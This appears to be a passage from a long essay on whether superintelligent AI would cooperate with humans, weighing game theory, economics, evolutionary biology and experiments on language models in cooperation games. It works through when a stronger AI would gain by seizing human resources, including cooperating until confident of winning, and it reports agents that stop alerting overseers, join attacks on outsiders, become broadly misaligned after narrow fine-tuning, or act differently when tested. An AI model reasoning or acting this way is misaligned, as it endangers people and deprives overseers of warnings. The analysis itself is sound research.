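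Heylighen and Bostrom agree that a machine needn't have an animal's drives. Heylighen concludes that a system with no urge to survive won't resist being shut down. But Bostrom thinks nearly any goal gives a system a reason to survive, because it can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists.

Dung offers a way to test part of this dispute. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for certain results so that it learns to earn more reward. They can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, however silly. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to teach a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If not, general ability would limit the goals a system could have, much as Heylighen believes.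 Researchers could train capable general systems toward narrow or strange goals and measure whether they lost general ability as they acquired those goals.

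## When a stronger party gains by cooperating with a weaker one

A paperclip maximiser would keep buying steel from people for as long as buying it produced more paperclips than taking it. So premise 4, that the cooperation includes humans, could be true even of a superintelligence that doesn't care about people, as long as cooperating with them serves its goals better than the alternatives. Premise 5, that being included is good for humans, needs further support, because a party can be useful to a larger whole and still be badly off within it.

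### What the weaker side has to add

Game theorists study lasting cooperation with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet round after round. They often assume that one defection ends cooperation for good. In each round, a player gets *T* for defecting while the other cooperates, *R* when both cooperate and *P* when both defect. In the payoffs used earlier, *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1.

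Later rounds count for less than earlier ones, either because the players are impatient or because they may not meet again. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1, a player who keeps cooperating gets

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every round after that:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

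Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so cooperation can last if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. A textbook chapter, *Supergames*, gets the same threshold for two firms that each earn 15 a period while both keep prices high. A firm that undercuts the other earns 25 once and 5 a period after that.

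Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In Northwestern University's course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If people knew when a superintelligence would stop needing them, they would have a reason to turn against it first.

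The standard game also assumes that neither player can eliminate the other. A much stronger player could seize the weaker one's land, energy and machines and carry on alone. Let *P* be what the stronger player earns per round by itself after the seizure. The numbers below are only illustrative and use a weight of 0.9, so cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

| Stronger side's earnings alone, per round | Value of seizing | Value of cooperating | Weight at which cooperation pays |
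| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 23.0 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 31.1 | 30 | 0.95 |

The stronger side does equally well by seizing or cooperating when it can earn about 2.78 a round alone. It earns 3 a round by cooperating, so the weaker side has to add at least about 0.22 a round to be worth keeping as a partner. A more patient superintelligence would accept a partner that added less. But no amount of patience would make it cooperate with a partner that added nothing, because it would keep what it had seized and earn just as much alone in every later round.

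### Rulers that take only some

Henry Thompson, an economist, thinks that the conditions for catastrophe are narrow. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that needs zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc, so it can trade for it or steal it. If people can punish theft, and punishing costs them less than putting up with it, the superintelligence trades. Thompson then makes people's position worse in three steps:

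- People can't punish the superintelligence, but there are several of them, and people can move from one to another. Each limits its theft so as not to drive away the people it steals from.
- There is only one superintelligence, and people can't escape it. It still takes only part of what they make, because people who keep nothing produce less for it to take later. This is Stewart's distinction between plundering and farming.
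- The superintelligence has no long-term stake in people. They can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and since nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, it has to pay in advance for what it wants.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a superintelligence that people can't punish, can't leave, and that thinks only of the short term.

Thompson's argument also depends on people having something that the superintelligence can't get more easily without them, as they do in all his cases. A superintelligence with its own mining machines would have little reason to leave zinc deposits in human hands. The threat to stop producing is also empty if machines can do the work. Even if Thompson is right, it doesn't follow that superintelligence would be benign. He grants that human welfare gets worse at each step, and people who can't leave a ruler that takes part of everything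 they make aren't free.

### Comparative advantage

The law of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo, is a well-known economic reason to think that the weaker side always has something to add. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch.

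| | Hours without trade | What it makes with trade | Hours with trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedonia | 26 | 60 buns and 15 hot dogs | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 hot dogs | 45 |

Freedonia sends 30 buns to Sylvania and receives 15 hot dogs in return. Both countries get the food they wanted with fewer hours of work, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods. A superintelligence better than people at everything might seem to have the same reason to trade with them.

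Yudkowsky replies that the arithmetic depends on the assumption that the workers will continue to exist. Horses could still pull things after people invented cars, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. He also points out that Europeans could profit from trading with Native Americans but could profit more by taking their land, because the Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

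*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to an assumption in Ricardo's example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. Each country can refuse to trade and make both goods itself, so it trades only if it gains. If England's ruler had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted the Portuguese to do the work they were most productive at, but whether they were better off would have depended on him. Horses were always in the position of the conquered Portuguese, since they never agreed to work for anyone and couldn't leave. Comparative advantage therefore shows that trade is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than conquest for the side that could win.

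Others argue that a superintelligence would leave people in peace because the solar system is so large that it wouldn't need the Earth. Yudkowsky replies that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to.

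A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* complains that he ignores a better argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks superintelligences might care a little about what happens to us. Sparing us would take less than a billionth of a superintelligence's income, so even very slight concern could be enough. But then we would survive because of what the superintelligence valued, not because it gained by cooperating with us.

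### When AI still needs repairs

The same problem can arise even if a system doesn't calculate its gains. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which selection acts on families of AI systems. Each system can spend some of its resources on a service to people, or spend everything on copying itself. Systems in one family share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all, and they may then need people to restore them.

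If people mostly restore the systems that helped them, helping works like insurance. A family of systems gives up some growth in normal times and is rescued after a failure. Making humanity richer in general isn't enough, because rival families that did nothing for people would benefit too, just as lazy wolves share the kill.

In the simplest case, people can tell perfectly which systems were helpful, and restoration is the only reward they offer. The share of its activity that a family devotes to helping people then settles at

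*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*h*,

or at zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each training cycle, *c* is the fraction of a system's resources that helping uses up, and *h* is the family's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it.

Suppose that *p* is 2% and *c* is 5%. A family that can't repair itself at all spends 40% of its activity on helping people. That share falls to about 20% if the family's own capacity for repair is a fifth of what people can offer, and to zero if it is about 41%. So selection stops favoring help while people are still much better at repairs than the machines are.

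The insurance also depends on people's judgment. With the same numbers and no self-repair, selection favours some help only if people identify the helpful systems correctly more than about 78% of the time. Checking takes effort and benefits everyone, so people have a reason to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some help, but too little for humans to survive.

A more hopeful result is that AI systems in the model can't drive humanity to extinction if they can't restore themselves at all, because a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to the next failure. All of these results follow from assumptions that Lo and Zhao chose, and they have no data on real AI populations to test them against. Still, they use a different method from the repeated game and reach much the same conclusion, that AI systems' dependence on people protects people only while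 it lasts, and only if people use it to reward the systems that help them.

### If it isn't sure it would win

A superintelligence might cooperate because an attempt to seize power could fail. In the repeated game with a weight of 0.9, a superintelligence that could earn 2.9 a round alone would get 31.1 from a successful seizure and 30 from cooperating. If failure would leave it with nothing, it would have to be more than 96% sure of success before trying. Doubt about success is therefore a strong deterrent when a successful seizure offers only slightly more than cooperation.

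The gain from cooperation is a much weaker reason for restraint when the prize is large. If human land and energy would let the superintelligence earn 30 a round alone, seizing them would be worth 275, and an 11% chance of success would be enough to justify trying. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the extreme example of an AI that values cat videos and could make 500 of them with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person could make a hundred in a day, and the world would last only that day, the AI would try to take the energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. It would accept worse odds if the world would last longer.

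Doubt can also fade. A superintelligence could cooperate while it gathered power and information, then stop once it was confident of winning.

An AI may even attack people because it is unsure what they intend. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's law, humans and advanced AIs will probably be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. An AI can't now own property or enforce a contract, so it can't count on a share of the benefits of peace. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would lose future trades by attacking. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety.

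These rights are a sensible way to turn a single dangerous choice into a repeated game, but cooperation in that game still requires people to contribute enough for the AI to prefer trading with them. An AI that grew rich under these rights might need people less each year. The rights also protect people only while courts can enforce them against the AI.

### Reputation among other powerful agents

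A superintelligence might deal with other superintelligences, perhaps including ones from other planets, and want them to trust it. If it cheated people, the others might expect it to cheat them too.

If a superintelligence mistreated humans, whether it lost the trust of others would depend on whether they saw their own position as similar to ours. A farmer who slaughters cows doesn't lose the trust of the people he sells the meat to, because they know that he treats customers and cows differently. Powerful humans have made the same distinction among people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments negotiated the rules for claiming territory in Africa without any African rulers taking part. Their treatment of Africans didn't stop them from making treaties with one another.

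A better version of the argument is that any superintelligence might one day meet a stronger one, so it has a reason to support and follow a norm of sparing the weak. This would protect people only if the stronger one would learn how the superintelligence had treated them and care about it, and were likely enough to appear that the risk outweighed the gain from taking the Earth. There is no evidence about any of these conditions. Superintelligences might also agree on a norm that protected one another but excluded anything as weak as a human.

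### The parts of larger wholes

Even if cooperation makes humans part of a larger whole, premise 5 still requires them to do well inside it. Mitochondria are the best-known example of a part that lost its independence. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes how their bacterial ancestor began to live with an archaeon, another kind of simple cell. The archaeon's descendants became the nucleus, and the mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the nucleus's control.

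Mitochondria have been enormously successful at multiplying, since nearly every animal, plant and fungus has them in its cells. But they can no longer live on their own. They presumably feel nothing, but people would mind a great deal if they lost their independence in this way.

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Selection can favour this because many of her genes survive through the queen's offspring. Hendrycks points out that people and machines have no such kinship. A person who died for a machine would therefore gain nothing, even in evolutionary terms.

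Livestock are closer to the situation we might face, because a more intelligent species decides how they live. Farmers feed chickens and protect them from foxes, but, as Agüera y Arcas remarked, large numbers don't make the birds winners. Farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at a few weeks old, although chickens can live for years. The stronger party may also find a substitute for the weaker one. People kept far fewer horses once tractors and cars could do their work.

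Conquered peoples are the most informative case, because they were human and could describe what happened to them. Some eventually gained from belonging to an empire. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all the free inhabitants of his empire, including people whose ancestors Rome had defeated. The contemporary historian Cassius Dio claimed that Caracalla did it to collect more tax. The grant left out slaves, and it came centuries too late for the people who had suffered the conquests. Under Spanish rule in the Andes, colonists took land and the government forced Indigenous villagers to work in the silver mines at Potosí. This fits the point in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* that a conqueror sometimes takes both land and labour.

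These peoples at least had some leverage, because their rulers needed their taxes, soldiers and labour, and a superintelligence might need none of these.

### Humans as part of a new individual

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI might together undergo a major evolutionary transition. Bownds (2025) reproduces the opening of their article in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Rainey and Hochberg imagine a single AI system, spread across the world's institutions, that doesn't copy itself. It advises people, mediates between them and changes its own code in response. As humans and AI grow more dependent on each other, selection might begin to act on the combination, as it acts on a whole cell rather than on its nucleus and mitochondria separately.

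*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI becomes the centre for information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in the influence AI already has on people's careers, choice of partners and access to education.

Selection could act on such combinations only if they reproduced and their offspring resembled them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested that this could happen if each child received an AI copied from the ones its parents used, so that families passed on a human and a machine together. In 2026 he added that it could also happen through companies. If a company stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI, someone could copy that AI to a new place,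 where it would recruit staff and build a similar company. Competition between such companies would favour those that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects that these companies would choose and keep employees partly for how well they complied with the AI.

Humans would lose control over their own lives. Rainey writes that in every known transition, the parts gave up much of their autonomy, and the side that started the process didn't necessarily end up in charge. Having built AI would give people no special claim to control once selection acted on the combination of humans and AI. They might end up like mitochondria, in a role that was "essential but subordinate". Hochberg finds the prospect less worrying, because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. He is right about many of them, but the stability belonged to the whole, as when a honeybee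 colony outlives thousands of its workers.

Rainey calls the analysis speculative. The route through families would be very slow, because a human generation takes 25 to 30 years and selection usually needs many generations. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 training cycles in one human generation, so the machines would be very different before selection had much effect on the families. Companies could copy themselves far more quickly. But people, unlike bacteria, can foresee such a change and pass laws against it, and the Max Planck Institute's account puts more weight on how societies govern the relationship than on the technology.

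Even the comparison with mitochondria may be too optimistic, because it assumes that people would stay essential. If machines could build their own power stations and successors, they would not need humans for energy or reproduction. Cells have stopped needing mitochondria at least once. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animals' guts, descends from cells that had mitochondria but now has none. Its ancestors got their energy in other ways and acquired bacterial genes that took over an essential job mitochondria do in other cells.

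## What evidence from AI systems can show

Researchers can copy an AI system, retrain it and put it in the same situation hundreds of times, but they can't rerun evolutionary events such as the origin of the mitochondrion. Experiments on AI can therefore test parts of the argument that researchers can't test using the history of life. None of the systems in these experiments is a superintelligence, so the experiments can show at most how behaviour changes with ability, training and competition.

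### What each view predicts

If the insight route holds, more capable systems should cooperate more than less capable ones. They should also cooperate with partners that can't repay them, because a system that helps only those who can repay may just be calculating its own benefit. And capable systems from different developers should develop similar values, even if their training differed.

The orthogonality thesis is harder to test. Its weakest version is only about what is possible, so it fits almost any experimental result. The stronger versions make predictions. If values come from training and not from ability, developers with different training methods should get systems that are about equally capable but have different values. Retraining should be able to change a system's values without making it less capable.

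The selection route predicts that cooperative agents will spread in populations that compete. For humans to benefit in the long run, their cooperation must also extend to outsiders who have little to offer the agents.

All these views predict cooperation in repeated games, where it can benefit even a selfish agent. Much of the research on AI and cooperation uses such games, and a finding that agents cooperate in them doesn't help us choose between the views. We learn more from cases in which cooperation doesn't benefit the agent.

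### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether such reasoning makes models more cooperative. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, play a one-round public goods game. The game works like the shared pot in the example for Stewart's theory. Here four players each keep or contribute 100 points, and the pot doubles instead of tripling. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 58%.

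They then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials of each game. The last column below comes from the dictator game, in which a model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner that has none.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to the public good | Average points given to the partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
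| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50 → 42 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41 → 32 |

The dictator game is the most relevant test of the insight route because the partner can't repay anything. The insight route predicts that reasoning models would give more, but they gave less in all four families. They still gave away more than a quarter of their points, so they weren't ruthless.

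Groups of reasoning models also earned less than groups of GPT-4o. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and four copies of the reasoning model o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models give freely because people trained them to behave in ways that people approve of. They trace the greed of reasoning models to the history of reasoning techniques, which they link to programs that beat humans at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The poker explanation seems doubtful, since developers train reasoning largely on mathematics and programming problems. A simpler explanation may be that those problems have right answers, so the models learn to look for one, and the textbook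 answer to a one-shot public goods game is to contribute nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a better chance to sustain cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group where they could not. Punishing someone took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Each player would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

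The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, and none ever counted as a free rider. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and counted as a free rider 69% of the time.

But more reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran another OpenAI model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest. Its earnings fell, though, from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, which is less than the players would have earned if nobody had contributed. This is probably because punishment destroys tokens.

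These models are old by the standards of 2026, and the gap between ordinary and reasoning models has since closed in at least one test. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four one-shot dilemmas, and all six defected throughout, with or without reasoning. This result doesn't support the insight route, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. The models' instructions gave them selfish goals, so their defection is better evidence of their obedience than of their values.

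### Similar skill, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison of current models, covering over 800,000 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were fairly similar in strategic skill. For example, their scores for coordinating with a partner ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. But in the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the game.

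The comparison between those two models isn't quite fair, because Affonso tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies, with one trial per condition, while the smaller ones also played against one another. But the difference remains among the smaller models, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%.

Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in its successor, GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies were making more capable models over this period, so cooperation should have moved in the same direction if ability alone determined it.

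This supports the view that values, or at least cooperative habits, come from training. But larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones of the same generation, which fits the insight route better. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their training text. If so, greater ability makes a model better at picking up the values in its training, which is reassuring only if those values are good.

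The last round of a game is better evidence of why a model cooperates. These models knew that the game would last ten rounds, so they could defect in the tenth without being punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and in none of them in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the tenth, whereas people usually do so 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, but grants that the Claude models may not have applied the argument for defecting at the end.

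Gemini 3 Pro would have seemed a reliable partner to anyone who watched only the first nine rounds, just as the paperclip maximiser might seem reliable to its steel suppliers.

Even the most cooperative models were selective. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, which cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5% with partners of bad reputation. These results look more like reciprocity than concern for everyone, although a partner that cheats is different from one that can't repay.

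### Values that change with training

The models' behaviour in games may not reflect stable values. Mazeika and colleagues addressed this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether the choices fitted a single consistent set of preferences. More capable models' choices fitted better.

The consistency of capable models' preferences is a reason to take their values seriously, since it suggests that these models do more than repeat opinions from their training text. But consistency doesn't make values good, as a paperclip maximiser's preferences would also be perfectly consistent. The argument that greater intelligence brings insight that favours cooperation would need capable models to agree with one another on cooperative values. Even then, the agreement would be hard to interpret, because they all learned from much the same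 text.

Retraining tests more directly whether values can change on their own. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, giving them further training on a narrow set of examples, to write code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model broadly misaligned, so that it gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. The retrained models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later researchers got the same effect in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

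One version of the effect needed only a very small adjustment to the model's internal settings. This probably left most of the model's ability intact, which fits the prediction that values can change while ability stays the same. A full test would measure both values and ability before and after the adjustment.

The same experiments are evidence against the stronger claim that a model's goals are separate parts that developers can swap one at a time. In them, training on code changed answers about society, so traits seem to be linked. Training a model to be considerate in a few situations might therefore make it more considerate in general, but a small mistake in training might also spoil much more than the developers were working on.

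The bundles aren't uniform, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied a lot from question to question. Using the model's internal activity before the narrow training, they could partly predict which answers would go wrong. So the earlier, general training seems to have shaped the result too, and a developer who fine-tunes a model is working with tendencies it already has.

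### Populations of competing agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of the selection route. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient received double the amount given. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors could see how generous their partners had recently been. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before forming their own. This process ran for ten generations.

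Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase among those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined among those running on GPT-4o. Even with Claude, it took hold in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes think there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a population slides into defection, which would mean that selection amplified the tendencies each population started with.

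The models in that experiment are now out of date. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran a different test with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a long prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 in which the better-scoring attitudes spread until one took over.

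When the three attitudes started with equal numbers and nobody made mistakes, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and instructions, and the neutral attitude narrowly beat it in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started as aggressive and a tenth of all moves flipped at random, aggression won between 52% and 77% of the time, depending on the combination. Aggressive agents made up 67% of the starting population, so aggression would have won about that often by chance. The mistakes and the aggressive majority had together removed most of cooperation's advantage.

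These players met for 1,000 rounds and could retaliate. Cooperation did worse in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where players could see how many others had cooperated in the last round but not who they were. The researchers simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant and tended to copy the set-up of anyone earning more. In larger groups, selfish assistants took over and everyone did poorly.

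The payoffs in the public goods game explain much of this. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor in a group of four gets back half its contribution, but in a group of 64 it gets back only about 3%. A tendency to cooperate that weakens as groups grow gives little reason to expect cooperation across a whole planet.

Cooperation can survive if the rules reward it. Tewolde and colleagues let their models sign contracts under which one player pays another for certain actions, or hand their decisions to a mediator that follows published rules. These two arrangements worked best. When they then simulated selection for the highest individual earnings, cooperation increased. Stewart would expect this, because the contracts play the same role as the managers in his theory, but a contract protects only the parties to it.

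Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found that selection also has side effects. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 20 agents sold answers to arithmetic problems. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. An agent earned 100 units of currency for every answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but the agent paid 1 for every unit of text it wrote. New agents with reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced agents that went bankrupt.

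Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. The average agent in the second market initially wrote about 309 units of text for a payment of 100, so it would have used up its reserve of 1,000 units of currency and gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer but were worse at arithmetic. Nobody intended to reward wrong answers, and the agents can't have been scheming because they didn't know the market's rules.

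Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording the instructions may have improved the answers on its own. Vallinder and Hughes did not run this comparison, so part of the growth in cooperation they saw may have come from the way Claude rewrote strategies, as they acknowledge.

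Consideration for outsiders could disappear the same way accuracy did. If checking whether a plan hurts a third party takes extra work that no customer pays for, agents that skip the check will have lower costs.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

None of these simulated populations included outsiders, because every agent was playing the game. The selection route's main prediction therefore remains largely untested.

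The closest thing to a test is *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of one language model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists, and rewarded them all for the group's result. This resembles selection between groups, since whatever helped the group became more common, although it is training rather than competition between separate agents. The agents became better colleagues, and the share that offered help to a teammate rose from 10% toward 60%.

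The researchers then put the model in situations it had not met in training. In one, each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them to hurt another team, or put them in a pool that benefited both teams. Early in training, agents spent 56% of their tokens to hurt the other team. This fell to about 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%. The agents became less hostile to the other team but did not become helpful to it. They kept the tokens they no longer spent on hurting it or gave them to their own team, and the shared pool never received more than 1%.

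In a public goods game, contributions peaked at 81% partway through training and later fell as low as 31% before recovering to about half. When players could punish free riders, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Training together had not made the players generally willing to contribute.

The most worrying result was that, in two scenarios, agents became much less likely to alert people to problems as training went on. In the first, agents could have taken control away from a committee of humans. Reassuringly, none did so in 300 runs. But early in training at least one agent in every run reported its concerns to an independent inspector, and later this happened in at most 7% of runs. In the second, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It kept refusing, but the share of runs in which anyone told the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. In a third scenario,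 where a company wanted engineers to sign a false safety report, reporting fell and then recovered.

Zarov and colleagues think the cause may be that training never rewarded the agents for contacting anyone outside the group, though their experiments can't confirm this. The agents became absorbed in their own group, as people in close-knit organisations sometimes do, but they didn't turn against people. An overseer who relied on them to raise the alarm would not have been warned.

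These scenarios reconstruct a real case from July 2026, in which many AI agents worked together to attack an outside company and none of them alerted a human, so they were cooperative without being benign. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that real AI systems can be highly capable and still behave badly.

Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned them to it at random. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) uses the same kind of test to study whether AI agents treat humans as a separate group, and reports a bias that depends on what the agents believe. If agents that have evolved or trained together favour one another over humans, the "clique selfishness" that Heylighen and Campbell saw in human groups would occur in machines too.

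### Why the results are hard to interpret

Every model in these experiments learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of moral advice and game theory. A model may therefore cooperate because it is following the advice, or defect because that is the textbook answer. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, and Li and Shirado avoided telling models that a game would be repeated, partly because the models might have read that cooperation is best in repeated games. These precautions help, but a model that has read hundreds of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma can probably recognise it from the payoffs.

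Training on human text makes it especially hard to test the idea that a superintelligence would work out for itself that cooperation is best. If capable models came to agree that it is, we couldn't tell whether they had worked it out or learned it from us. To find out, developers would have to train a capable model on text containing little about ethics or cooperation, which would be difficult.

Developers also train their models to be helpful and agreeable. GPT-4o's 96% cooperation rate may reflect this training more than any view about cooperation, and the large differences between companies' models suggest that training choices matter a lot. A company that wanted its model to bargain harder could presumably train it to.

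A model may also behave differently when it can tell someone is testing it. Li and Shirado's instructions to every model began "You are participating in a study." Good behaviour under these conditions is weak evidence. Bad behaviour is also ambiguous, since a model that defects in an obvious game might not cheat a real person. The refusals Zarov and colleagues recorded have the same problem, because a fictional cyberattack may be easy to recognise as fictional.

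Games also differ greatly from the situation that matters most, in which an AI system no longer needs people and could defeat them, and which researchers can't safely create. The points in a game are worth nothing to the model, and no player can take over the game and keep everything. In the studies by Zúñiga Bolívar and by Willis and colleagues, the researchers also told the models which attitude to adopt, so the results show which strategies succeed rather than which ones the models would choose.

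Learning from human text, helpfulness training and awareness of tests could all make an AI model look kinder than it is. This is a bigger problem for the claim that intelligence brings good values than for the claim that it doesn't guarantee them, because the first has to hold for capable systems in general. The second needs only one clear case of a capable system with bad values, however it came to have them.

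Someone who believes in the insight route can reply that today's models aren't intelligent enough to have the insight, but later ones will be. That may be true, and no experiment on current systems can rule it out. But then current systems can't support the view either, even when they cooperate.

Better experiments could test both routes. For the insight route, developers could train several copies of one model toward different values, including indifference to strangers, and then make every copy more capable through training that has nothing to do with cooperation. They could then test the copies in realistic work where a third party stands to lose and can't retaliate. If the insight route is right, the copies should become more alike and more considerate. For the selection route, researchers could add bystanders to a market like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built and measure how the agents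 treat them, with and without selection.

| Observation | If insight brings cooperation | If values come from training | If selection brings cooperation | Findings so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation as ability grows | It rises | It can rise or fall | It depends on what competition rewards | Reasoning reduced it in the models that Li and Shirado tested; larger models often cooperated more within a generation, according to Affonso |
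| Partners that can't repay | Capable systems help them more | It depends on the training | Surviving agents come to help them | Reasoning models gave them less, according to Li and Shirado |
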